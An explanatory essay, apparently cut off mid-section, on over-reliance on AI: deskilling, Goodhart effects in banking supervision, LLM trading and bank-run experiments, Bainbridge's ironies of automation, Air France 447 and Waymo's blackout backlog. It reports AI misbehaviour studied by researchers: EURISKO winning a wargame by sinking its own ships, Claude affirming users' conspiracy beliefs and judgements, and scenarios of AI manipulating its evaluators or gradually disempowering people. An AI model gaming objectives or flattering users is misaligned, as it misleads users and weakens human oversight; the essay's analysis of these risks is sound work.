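Many skills have faded without much regret. For example, satellite navigation has made people worse at finding their way, and most of them accept the trade-off. In a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) apply this reasoning to the Polish doctors and prefer the term "skill reallocation". A doctor who puts less effort into scanning each image may put more into exposing the whole lining of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. The researchers consider this shift safe as long as hospitals preserve the abilities needed when the AI is absent or misleading, for example through regular practice without it. The Polish study did not measure whether the doctors' other work improved.

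One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre sums up a blunter version of the reply as "who cares if more cancer is identified". The Polish clinics are a poor example of this benefit, because they found adenomas in a smaller share of patients after AI was introduced, whether or not it was in use. A much larger American study is a better example. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at veterans' hospitals that received an AI system and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at those that did not, a gain of 4.9 percentage points relative to the hospitals without AI.

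Suppose a clinic gains 4.9 points whenever the AI is on and, taking the Polish result at face value, loses 6.0 whenever it is off. The clinic has a net gain if the AI is off for less than about 45% of examinations, so losing the system for two days a year would do little harm. This calculation treats every missed adenoma as equally serious and assumes that doctors can tell when the AI is not working. If the system is running but performing badly on a new kind of patient, the doctors' skills have weakened and the clinic does not know it needs them.

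A skill can also remain necessary for checking a task after it is no longer needed for doing it. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing out of their quiz partly because an AI query or a web search easily corrects mistakes in syntax, the detailed rules of a programming language. Forgetting syntax therefore matters little, but an engineer who can't tell why a program fails can no longer supervise the AI that wrote it. The AI users were furthest behind in diagnosing these failures.

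## How long-term consequences drop out of view

An engineer who can't diagnose a faulty program still finds out quickly that it is faulty. Some decisions, such as how much risk a bank takes, can look right for decades before the damage appears. People who rely on AI for work with quick results may come to rely on it for these decisions too, even though early results are weak evidence of whether the decisions were good.

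### From quick results to late consequences

The process has four steps. Take a bank as an example:

1. The bank adopts AI for a task with fast, measurable feedback, such as screening card payments for fraud.
2. Good results build trust. Fraud losses fall, and managers can put a figure on the savings.
3. The AI's role widens. The bank uses similar systems to approve loans, then to decide how much risk the whole bank should take. A bad loan may take years to default, and excessive risk may do no harm until the next crisis.
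4. Managers judge the new decisions by measures that the AI already improves, such as processing speed, cost per loan and this year's profit. These look good, so the role widens again.

Managers can respond sensibly to the evidence at every step and still lose sight of long-term consequences, because evidence of those consequences is not yet available. More careful checking helps when an error is visible, but it can't show today whether a borrower will repay a loan in ten years.

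Goodhart's law helps explain the last step. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, argued in the 1970s that a statistical pattern tends to break down once authorities use it to control people's behaviour. For example, banks with more capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses) are generally safer, so regulators set minimum levels. This gave banks a reason to raise their reported capital without becoming safer. Daníelsson and Uthemann (2023) note in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* that before the 2008 crisis, the reported capital of institutions that later failed gave no sign of trouble.

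AI can add to this pressure because it searches through more ways to raise a score. In the 1980s, a program called EURISKO beat its human opponents in a naval wargame by sinking its own slowest ships, which kept the rest of the fleet manoeuvrable. The rules did not forbid this because a human admiral would already know not to do it.

The "myopia of learning" explains why organisations drift towards quick results even when nobody sets a target. Daniel Levinthal and James March's *The Myopia of Learning* (1993) argues that learning from experience tends to overlook the distant future, distant parts of the larger system, and failures. Organisations get better at what they already do, which makes the alternatives look worse. Suppose a familiar method scores 10 this year, and a new one scores 6 but would score 15 after five years of practice. A firm that compares this year's results will keep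 the familiar method, and the practice it gains will widen the gap. If AI then raises the familiar method's score to 13, the new method will look even worse, although it would still score 15 after five years of practice.

### Daily supervision and crisis prevention

In *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (2022), Jón Daníelsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, and his colleagues Macrae and Uthemann apply similar reasoning to financial supervision. They separate day-to-day work, such as catching fraud and limiting losses at individual firms, from preventing crises years or decades ahead. They argue that AI suits the daily work but faces serious problems with crisis prevention.

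| | Daily supervision | Crisis prevention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data | Many records of similar events | Few crises, each different |
| Rules | Written down and mostly fixed | Change after a crisis, and sometimes during one |
| Goals | Clear, such as detecting fraud | Vague, such as keeping the system stable |
| Cost of an error | Usually small and easy to correct | Up to trillions of dollars |

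A typical member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has a systemic financial crisis in one year out of 43. If every year carried the same risk, about half of supervisors would complete a 30-year career without a crisis in their own country.

Such rare losses are easy to miss when judging an AI system. Suppose AI-set limits earn a bank an extra $2 million in each ordinary year and lose it $100 million in a crisis year. If a crisis occurs on average once every 43 years, the bank can expect to gain $84 million and lose $100 million over that period, so the system is a bad investment. But there is a 79% chance that a ten-year review would find only gains. Combining records from many countries provides more crises to learn from, though many of those would be parts of the same international crisis.

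The crises also differ in their details, although Daníelsson and Uthemann trace them all to the same three weaknesses: heavy borrowing, a rush for the safest assets under stress, and a system too opaque for firms to know whom to trust. In 2008, the main channel was risky mortgages packaged into complex securities. Banks kept the parts of these securities that their risk models handled poorly, and supervisors learned only afterwards which data would have revealed this.

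Long-term consequences drop out of view partly because of a selection effect. Authorities act against the dangers they foresee, so most of the crises that still happen are ones they didn't foresee. Successful prevention leaves no crisis in the record, which makes it hard to reward or for an AI system to learn from.

Old data can also mislead because banks change their behaviour when the rules change. This is a concept shift, since the same warning sign may call for a different response under the new rules. During a crisis, governments may change the rules within days or invent new methods. The Swiss authorities needed emergency legal changes to deal with Credit Suisse, and in 1992 Sweden's central bank devised a way of splitting failed banks into a "good bank" and a "bad bank". An AI system trained on earlier rescues would have had no example of the Swedish method.

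These arguments are strongest for models that learn from numerical records. A language model can also read histories of past crises and the minutes of rescue meetings. The best models can now work out the rules of an unfamiliar game, but a government, unlike a player, can't restart a banking crisis to try another plan. Human supervisors also find crises very hard, as they did in 2008, so AI's difficulty with crises doesn't by itself make people the better choice.

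### How advice becomes a decision

Daníelsson and Uthemann doubt that supervisors could limit AI to giving advice for long. In their account, supervisors first see the AI give good advice on routine matters, then use it to look for weak points in the financial system and simulate possible responses. When a crisis comes, the AI may offer one option that looks sensible and several that look disastrous. Supervisors can formally reject its advice, but they have no other analysis to base a decision on and no time to produce one, so in practice the AI makes the decision. They may also be unable to turn it off, because other essential work depends on it.

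In *AI and financial stability*, a talk to banking supervisors, Daníelsson (2025) said that promises to always keep a human in the loop are usually not credible as long as AI saves significant money. He compared AI's growing role to the Peter principle, the idea that organisations promote people who do well until they reach a job they can't do.

This is a forecast of how institutions will behave. In 2024, Daníelsson and Uthemann described financial authorities' use of AI as mostly routine forecasting, simple text analysis and basic data processing, but they based this description on anecdotes. A supervisor might also keep a second model or a team of analysts for comparison. A second model would help less if both models came from the same vendor. If a bank and its supervisor use the same AI, for instance, the supervisor may miss a mistake that the AI led the bank to make.

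Daníelsson and Uthemann propose six criteria for deciding where authorities should use AI. The table shows how they apply them to three tasks.

| Criterion | Fraud and consumer protection | Failure of a small bank | Global crisis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data to learn from | Ample | Limited | Very rare or unavailable |
| How far the rules can change | Very little | Partly | Completely |
| Goals | Clear | Clear | Complex and conflicting |
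| Authority to decide | One decision-maker | Mostly one | Many, in several countries |
| Responsibility for harm | Mostly clear | Mostly clear | Unclear even afterwards |
| Consequences of mistakes | Small | Moderate | Very severe |

The ratings are the economists' judgements, and the scheme has no rule for weighing a good rating on one criterion against a bad one on another. A task can also change category while the AI is working on it. If the failure of a small bank frightens depositors elsewhere, an AI approved for small failures may be advising on a national crisis within days.

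### Calmer days and faster crises

In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (2024), Daníelsson and Uthemann predict that AI will reduce everyday price swings but make extreme events worse. If they are right, a regulator who judges AI by daily market stability will see improvement while the danger from extreme events grows.

In their model, each investor can stay in the market or run, which means selling assets or withdrawing money. Staying costs c and pays b if there is no crisis. Running pays zero whether or not there is a crisis. A crisis happens if the share of investors who run is greater than θ, the strength of the financial system on a scale from about 0 to 1.

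An investor at the tipping point has no idea how many others will run, so treats every share from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The chance of no crisis then equals the system's strength, θ, and staying is worth bθ − c on average. This is zero when θ = c/b, so investors run if θ is below c/b.

AI enters the model through its speed. People who try to run succeed only with probability p, because others may get out first, while AI systems always succeed. If AI systems make up a share μ of investors, the tipping point becomes:

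θ* = (c/b) × [(1 − μ)p + μ]

Suppose c/b is 0.5 and p is 0.6. The tipping point is 0.30 if none of the investors are AI systems, 0.40 if half are and 0.50 if all are. If the system's strength is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance of a crisis rises from 30% to 50%.

The calm days come from better information. As investors' private estimates of the system's strength become more precise, the tipping point stays the same, but fewer investors run by mistake when the system is sound, and more run together when it isn't.

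In this formula, the extra danger comes entirely from AI being faster than people. If people could always get out in time, p would be 1 and the share of AI investors would make no difference. People may already be nearly that fast. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank asked to withdraw more than $40 billion in a single day in March 2023, according to *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026). Daníelsson and Uthemann also argue that AI systems will act alike because they learn from similar data, which could cause runs even if AI were no faster than people. They derive these effects from assumptions about AI and do not estimate their size from market data.

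### Whether AI traders herd less than people

Experiments at the US Federal Reserve suggest the opposite. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, had four language models play a trading game that 32 finance professionals had played in an earlier study. The players trade an asset whose value starts at 50. In the simpler version, the value always changes to 0 or 100. In the other version, it has only a 15% chance of changing and otherwise stays at 50. When the value changes, players receive a private signal about the direction that is right 70% of the time, and they see what earlier traders did. Herding means ignoring the signal to follow the majority.

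In the simpler version, the models followed their own signals in 61% of decisions and the professionals did so in 46%. In the other version, where the price was slower to reflect what traders knew, the figures were 97% and 51%. The models never herded in either version. Hansen and Lee conclude that AI advice could lead to fewer price bubbles.

However, the models earned less than they could have. At one point in the slower-price version, earlier traders had bought four times and sold once, and the price was 62. A model with a bad signal valued the asset at 30 and sold. But each purchase was evidence of a good signal, which multiplies the odds of a high value by 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or 2.33. Three more purchases than sales make the odds about 12.7 to 1. The bad signal cuts them to 5.4 to 1, which still makes the asset worth about 84 (or 83 after allowing for traders who act at random), so the model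 should have bought.

Hansen and Lee (2026) report what happened in this version when they told the models how to make the most profit:

| | Professionals | AI, ordinary instructions | AI, profit-maximising instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Followed own signal | 50.9% | 97.4% | 18.7% |
| Herded | 6.2% | 0% | 47.4% |
| Average expected payoff | – | 3.80 | 14.95 |

A trading firm would presumably prefer the instructions with four times the payoff, so the low rate of herding may not last in commercial use. The new herding had a rational basis, because other people's trades carry information, but it can speed up price movements that later reverse. This is another case where profit, which is quick to measure, improves while nobody measures the effect on the whole market.

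A simple change of colour also made the models much less reliable. When Hansen and Lee used green for good signals and red for bad ones, the models followed the signals 98.5% of the time. With the colours reversed, they followed them only 50.8% of the time and did the opposite in a quarter of decisions. All four models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

Even a model that never copies other traders could contribute to the danger that Daníelsson and Uthemann describe, because firms that use the same model can all sell at once. Similarly, AI weather models may all fail to predict the same record-breaking weather.

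Other experiments give conflicting results on how AI traders behave. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), AI traders kept prices near an asset's underlying value and produced fewer booms and busts than people, though their results were also more alike. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that AI traders reproduced human habits, such as expecting recent price trends to continue, and that this measurably affected market stability. *Machine Spirits* (2026) may explain part of the conflict. It found that models vary widely, and suggests that the reassuring results may come from experiments with too little variety among the traders.

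Fu and colleagues simulated bank runs in which 15 copies of one model decided over 12 rounds whether to leave their money in a bank that would survive if enough of them stayed. Across seven models, the bank failed in 77% of simulations. When depositors could form groups and make binding promises to stay, the failure rate fell to 26%. The 77% doesn't show that AI depositors are more prone to panic than human ones, because no people played and the researchers set up the bank so that the depositors' choices would determine whether it survived.

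None of this evidence comes from real markets. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of AI trading agents, reports that none of the studies it reviewed had applied existing measures of herding to AI agents in live trading.

### Chatbot ratings and software maintenance

Outside finance, researchers have compared quick approval with later regret in real conversations. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an automated tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a conversation could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their own values. Examples include Claude confirming a user's belief in a conspiracy, declaring a user's partner "toxic", and writing personal messages that the user sent unchanged.

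Severe cases were rare. Anthropic's summary of the study gives rates of about 1 in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Users mostly asked for this kind of help themselves, with questions such as "what should I do?"

The researchers also found that, among conversations users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of positive ratings than average. The share fell below average when there were signs that users had acted on Claude's value judgements or used its words, and some of these users expressed regret. But people who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still gave good ratings.

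This matters for training because developers use human preferences to decide which answers a model should give. Anthropic had trained a preference model, a program that scores answers during training, to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. When Sharma and colleagues tested it, it sometimes scored the more disempowering answer higher. Immediate ratings also miss any regret users feel after the conversation ends.

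The study mostly measured the potential for harm because the researchers couldn't see what happened after the conversations. Disempowerment potential became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but people who rate conversations may not be typical users, and the increase could reflect a change in who gave ratings.

Software is a useful place to look for long-term consequences, because programmers may have to maintain code for years after writing it. In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 151 participants, most of them professional developers. Some used AI to add a feature to a program and others worked without it. The AI users typically finished about 30% sooner. New participants then extended the resulting code without AI, and they took about as long with the AI-assisted code as with the rest.

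*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) did find a lasting problem. It compared open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool, with similar projects that didn't. Adopters produced code much faster at first, but the gain faded within months. The increase in code complexity and in warnings from automated quality checks lasted, and the researchers' analysis suggests that it slowed later work. Projects chose for themselves whether to adopt Cursor, so other differences could explain part of the result. The two studies are compatible if the problem builds up over many changes, since the experiment tested only one change.

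Researchers have measured parts of the process. People approve of some answers that they later regret, and early gains in speed can come with more complex code. But researchers have not followed an organisation from its first successful use of AI to the neglect of a long-term goal. The claim that people who come to trust AI on routine tasks will also trust it on decisions with late consequences is still an inference from how organisations have behaved in the past. To test it, researchers could follow similar agencies that adopt AI at different times and record how much time and money each spends on long-term risks.

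### Optimising what people can measure

Paul Christiano, who helped develop ways to train AI from human feedback, made a much broader version of this argument in *What failure looks like* (2019). Machine learning works best when a developer can try something, measure the result and adjust. He argued that it would therefore make society better at reaching easily measured goals, while goals that are hard to measure fell behind. For example, AI might help a police force reduce reported crime more than actual crime, or help a company raise its profits in ways that don't benefit its customers.

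People would notice some of these failures and improve the measures, and Christiano expected that to work for a while. Eventually the systems would become too complicated for people to understand and too good at influencing the people meant to judge them, but no single moment would stand out as the time to stop.

The main question is whether people can improve their measures as fast as AI learns to exploit them. AI could also help improve the measures. If a police force discouraged victims from reporting crimes, for example, AI could make it cheap to survey thousands of residents and find crimes that went unreported. It is harder to see how a survey could reveal a failure that appears only in 30 years.

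Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that a process like this could end in an existential catastrophe, here meaning a permanent loss of human control over the future. Ordinary people have some influence over companies and governments because companies need workers and governments need taxpayers. That influence shrinks as AI takes over more of the work. Each decision to replace people with AI can make sense to the company or agency that makes it, so the outcome does not require a hostile AI or a sudden leap in ability.

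Sharma and colleagues suggest an intermediate stage in which people working with AI outcompete people working without it. If the AI also moves its users' work away from their own values, economically and culturally important work will reflect human values less well, even though people are still formally in charge.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. Mass unemployment or a loss of public trust could interrupt that progress by leading voters to restrict AI while they still had the power to do so, or by disrupting the economy that pays for AI development.

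Another objection is that AI systems that faithfully served their users could warn them about the loss of influence and help them organise against it. This would work only if people acted on the warnings even when doing so left them worse off. A company that kept human managers for the sake of society would pay the whole expense but receive only a tiny part of the benefit. Laws that apply to every company could solve this problem within one country, but not between countries.

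The evidence for the full scenario is indirect. The Claude study shows that some users hand over personal decisions, though most conversations don't involve this. It can't show whether companies and governments will stop responding to people.

### When AI helps with the long term

AI could also draw attention to long-term consequences. Daníelsson and Uthemann cite several studies in which machine learning improved the prediction of financial crises, although they doubt that the improvement extends to unprecedented ones. Even an imperfect forecast may help, because managers can weigh an estimate of the next decade's risk against this year's profit.

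AI also makes it faster to get a second opinion. Daníelsson's talk included an example from January 2025, when the Bank of Canada estimated that 25% American tariffs would reduce the country's output by 6%. The Chinese AI DeepSeek built its own economic model in 12 seconds and estimated 4%, with a range of 1% to 8%. An agency that can test hundreds of scenarios in a day can examine unlikely ones that it never had the staff to study, though the speed doesn't make the AI's estimates right.

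The time that AI saves could also go to long-term work. Suppose an agency's staff work 4,000 hours a week, with 3,600 on routine cases and 400 on long-term risks, and AI halves the routine work. If the agency keeps all its staff, it can spend up to 2,200 hours on long-term risks. If it instead cuts staff until routine cases again take up 90% of their time, it will have only 200 of its remaining 2,000 hours for long-term risks. Its case-processing figures would be the same either way, so a government that looked only at those figures would cut staff because that is cheaper.

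## What happens when the system fails and people must take over

An agency that cuts its staff to fit the routine workload also cuts the people who would take over if the AI failed. The remaining staff may have little recent practice and a poor idea of what the system has been doing. They may also be too few to handle the work, because unfamiliar conditions often affect many cases at once.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

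Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is the classic account of this problem, based mainly on industrial plants. Designers who think human operators are unreliable try to remove them, but still leave them the tasks the designers don't know how to automate. The operator then has to watch the machine and take over when it goes wrong.

Taking over an automated plant requires more skill than running it by hand every day, because something has usually gone wrong already. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new setting smoothly and in few steps, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. After years of only monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like the inexperienced one. It is then hard to tell whether a strange reading comes from the original fault or from the operator's own clumsy correction.

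The operator also lacks a picture of the current situation. Bainbridge mentions that people who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking control, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to step in suddenly doesn't have time to do this.

After about half an hour of monitoring, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where very little happens. Plants therefore use alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A control system can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

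She saw a contradiction in training operators to follow instructions and then relying on their intelligence when the instructions don't cover a situation. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a later essay on her paper, takes this further and argues that variability in how people work, which designers tend to treat as a defect, is indispensable. Her paper's "final irony" is that the most successful systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators hardly ever face a real failure.

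Bainbridge drew on practical experience and a few earlier studies, and she did not estimate how much harm these problems cause. The studies of doctors, students and programmers described earlier test whether parts of her argument apply to AI, but only on familiar tasks.

### What a lower catch rate costs

The system in the earlier example gets 1% of routine cases and half of unfamiliar ones wrong. On 9,900 routine cases and 100 unfamiliar ones, it makes 99 + 50 = 149 errors, so it is still 98.5% accurate. The damage depends on how many of the errors people catch. In the last column, a missed error counts as 1 unit of harm in a routine case and 20 in an unfamiliar one.

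| Errors that people catch | Routine errors missed | Unfamiliar errors missed | Total missed | Weighted harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% of both kinds | 19.8 | 10 | 29.8 | 220 |
| 80% of routine, 20% of unfamiliar | 19.8 | 40 | 59.8 | 820 |
| 20% of both kinds | 79.2 | 40 | 119.2 | 879 |

When the share of AI errors that people catch falls from 80% to 20%, four times as many errors get through, even though the AI is as accurate as before.

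The middle row describes people who can still spot ordinary mistakes but have lost the ability to deal with unfamiliar ones. If all errors are equally harmful, their results are about a third of the way from the best row to the worst. When errors are weighted by harm, they do nearly as badly as people who miss most errors of both kinds, because the unfamiliar 1% of cases accounts for about 91% of the harm the AI would do unchecked. An employer might never notice, because a random audit of 100 cases would contain one unfamiliar case on average and would mostly measure how well people catch ordinary errors, which do less harm.

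The factor of 20 is arbitrary. In some work unfamiliar errors are no worse than others, but they tend to be worse where people have prepared only for what they have seen before, as with record heat.

### Air France 447

The best-known failure of this kind, on Air France flight 447, involved conventional automation. The flight left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009. According to the official French investigation, BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), the captain left the cockpit at around 2:02 (Universal Time), leaving two copilots at the controls. At 2:10:05 the airspeed readings went wrong, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes that supply them. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode with fewer automatic protections.

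The airspeed fault was temporary, but the copilots made control inputs that destabilised the aircraft, and they did not connect the lost readings with the procedure for it. They also did not recognise that the aircraft was approaching a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. The aircraft had already stalled when the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the readings failed. The crew never diagnosed the stall, and the aircraft hit the Atlantic at 2:14:28, killing all 228 people on board. The crew had 4 minutes and 23 seconds between the first fault and the impact, far less time than Bainbridge's operators took to get to know a plant that was working normally.

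AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes that the stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Airbus and Air France already knew about the probes' weakness, and modifications began two days before the accident. The European regulator had studied earlier icing events and decided not to make the modifications compulsory. The BEA addressed its 41 recommendations to several authorities, covering subjects from cockpit design and flight simulators to the regulators' own oversight, so it did not treat the accident as only the crew's failure.

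The analogy with AI is weak in some respects. The autopilot followed rules that engineers had written, so it had no training data to extrapolate from. It also stopped when its inputs became unreliable, which many AI systems don't do. The pilots faced an abrupt handover, but users of a chatbot or a weather model may get no handover, because the model keeps producing normal-looking output. Most people who use AI at work also have more time than the pilots' four minutes, so they can ask a colleague.

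One accident can't show that automation had weakened the pilots' skills, because investigators would have to compare them with similar pilots who flew by hand more often. The accident does show that a system can stop at the right moment and sound an alarm, and still leave people unable to recover.

### The San Francisco blackout

Waymo's robotaxis are a closer parallel, because they rely on machine learning and people help them from a distance. When a car's software can't determine what to do, it sends a question to a remote assistant, whose advice the software can accept or reject. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. They don't monitor cars continuously, so an assistant may know nothing about a situation until the question arrives. Bainbridge described the same lack of a current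 picture among plant operators, although confirming that a junction is clear takes less knowledge than running a plant.

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The outage began at 1:09 pm and peaked two hours later, according to Smart Cities Dive. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sometimes requested confirmation from a human assistant that it was safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time the requests arrived together and formed a backlog, and some cars stood at junctions waiting for a reply.

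In March 2026, the city's supervisors held a hearing on the failure. Waymo's data showed 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and a spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 cars had entered the affected area, an average of about two stops per car. Some reports mistook the number of stops for the number of cars. Waymo had suspended the service on the evening of the failure, when it became clear that the electricity company had been too optimistic about restoring power.

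KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo's roadside staff or tow trucks had to retrieve cars 62 times, after about 4% of the stops. Even so, the stops disrupted emergency services. One of the city's emergency dispatchers spent 53 minutes on hold on Waymo's hotline for emergency services, and the mayor ended up contacting the company's leaders himself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, found that stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

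Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure". According to Waymo, the cars requested help, as a well-calibrated system should in unfamiliar conditions, but too many sent requests at once.

The checks may even have been a case of under-reliance. Waymo responded by giving the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively and consult people less. That is an improvement if the cars would have been right without the check. The 7,000 crossings suggest that they often would have been, though Waymo hasn't said how many an assistant confirmed.

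Waymo is also the main source for the backlog. Before the company gave its explanation, outside experts suspected that the blackout had cut the cars' mobile connection to the assistants, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The long waits on the emergency hotline suggest that Waymo's staff were overloaded, which fits the company's explanation but doesn't prove it.

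### When every unit needs help at once

A fallback that is large enough on every ordinary day can be far too small in an emergency. Suppose each of 3,000 cars has a 1% chance of needing an assistant in any given minute, and each request takes a minute to answer. On average, 30 cars need help each minute, and if the requests are independent, the chance that more than 70 need it in a given minute is less than one in a billion. A manager planning from records of ordinary days would conclude that 70 assistants were plenty.

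Requests are no longer independent in a blackout, because the same event causes hundreds of cars to send them. If 800 cars send requests at the same moment and each request now takes two minutes, 70 assistants who do nothing else need about 23 minutes to answer them all. Spread evenly over 11 hours, the same requests would keep fewer than three assistants busy.

These request rates are invented, and the real ones aren't public. When a US senator asked seven companies about remote assistance, none disclosed how often assistants have to help, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

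A backlog can also make itself worse. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith points out that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests can cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone would. Pictures from the blackout showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Helping a car in the middle of such a jam achieves nothing until the car in front moves, so assistants need to know which to help first. Smith suggests this is difficult when the system treats each car as independent.

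Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it was simple and cheap, and thought the hard cases were processes that can't just stop, such as an aircraft in flight. Robotaxis can be a harder case than they look by this standard. Stopping is usually safe for a single car, but several hundred stopped cars can block a city's junctions, which may be dangerous for the city.

People who check an AI's output face the same problem. In the 10,000-case example, suppose reviewers have time to examine 20 unfamiliar cases a day and catch 80% of the errors in those cases. If the 100 unfamiliar cases arrive over several months, the reviewers catch 40 of the 50 errors. If all 100 arrive on one day and none can wait, the reviewers examine 20 of them, which contain about ten errors, and catch about eight. They now catch about 16% of all the errors instead of 80%, although they are as skilled and attentive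 as before.

Unfamiliar conditions often affect many places or organizations at once. One heatwave can break records across a whole region, and one financial crisis can threaten many banks in the same week. When they all use the same software, more systems may need human help at the same time, because every copy is likely to have trouble with the same conditions. Myrna Melgar, who chaired the hearing in San Francisco, called Waymo's support operation "adequate for the day-to-day."

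### Floods and recalls

Waymo's cars had trouble again on 18 November 2026, when heavy rain flooded streets across San Francisco. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*, describes a car that stopped in front of water spouting from manholes and blocked one of the few passable lanes. Across the city, a passenger spent an hour and a half in a Waymo that pulled over about ten times at flooded streets. He couldn't reach the company's support line and guessed that too many people were calling it. If he was right, this second fallback was overloaded, as the first had been in the blackout.

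The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, an entry in a register of robot incidents, reports that Waymo said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet before pausing the service at around 11 am. The smaller fleet still blocked traffic. Waymo stopped earlier for the next storm. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that on 22 November the company announced a pause starting at 4 am the next day because of forecasts of severe rain and very high tides.

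Earlier in the year, Waymo had dealt with the opposite error, when it recalled cars that could drive into flooded lanes on higher-speed roads. A second recall followed within two months, in June. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* reports that it covered 3,871 cars, which could enter freeway lanes closed for construction and drive along them at speed.

Making the software more cautious reduces missed dangers, such as driving into deep water, but increases false alarms, such as stopping at a shallow puddle, which send more work to the fallback. No public evidence shows whether the fix for flooded roads contributed to the stops in November, but a company that makes its cars more cautious needs to prepare for more stops.

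Shared software also has a large advantage, since Waymo could update its whole fleet after the blackout faster than any city could retrain all its human drivers. But the update dealt with traffic signals that had gone dark, and the next widespread failure involved water. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that the cars keep meeting unexpected situations as the service expands to 15 American cities and beyond.

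### Whether people would do better

People also do badly in these conditions. On the morning of the November flood, San Francisco's firefighters rescued two people stranded in their cars. During the blackout, police had to direct traffic by hand, and the city advised residents to stay at home. Waymo attributes the gridlock primarily to the scale of the outage and the number of dead signals. Neither the company's account nor the city's compares Waymo's cars with human drivers at the same junctions, so they don't show whether the cars made things worse than human drivers would have.

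One advantage of human drivers in a blackout is that each decides alone when to cross, so their mistakes are more varied and they don't all wait for the same 70 people.

Even if robotaxis perform worse in emergencies, they could still reduce total harm. Waymo told the March hearing that its cars in San Francisco had 88% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers. If that figure is right, a blackout would have to cause a great deal of harm to cancel the gain.

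The figure comes from the company and counts only crashes, so it excludes cases where a car delays an ambulance without hitting anything. It also reflects mostly ordinary driving, so it reveals little about how the cars would perform in a future disaster. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Koopman said of the blackout, "If this had been an earthquake, it would have been a problem."

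The 10,000-case example shows when rare failures outweigh everyday gains. Suppose people working without AI would get 3% of the routine cases and 30% of the unfamiliar ones wrong. They would make 297 + 30 = 327 errors. With the AI and inattentive checkers, who catch only 20% of its errors, about 119 errors remain. But 40 of those are in unfamiliar cases, ten more than people would make alone. People working alone therefore do less harm only if an error in an unfamiliar case is more than about 22 times as harmful as one in a routine case. If the checkers catch 80% of both kinds of error, the AI does less harm however much worse one kind is than the other.

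The 30% figure depends on people having stayed in practice. An organisation that has relied on AI for years may not be able to return to that level at short notice, even if it was right to adopt the AI.

Switching a system off is also less useful when people depend on it. Waymo could pause its service because its passengers had other ways to travel, though the blackout also reduced the city's rail services. Smith has called for emergency plans that account for mass dependence on automated vehicles. In a city where most people no longer owned a car, a pause like the one in November could leave them with no way to evacuate.

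## Ways to limit over-reliance and prepare for unfamiliar conditions

The harm from over-reliance depends on how often the AI is wrong, how often people accept its errors and how much damage each error does. An organisation can try to reduce any of the three. Researchers have mostly tested ways to make people accept fewer errors, in short experiments on ordinary cases. Changes to the AI or to fallback procedures address unfamiliar conditions more directly, but researchers have run fewer controlled tests of them.

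### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

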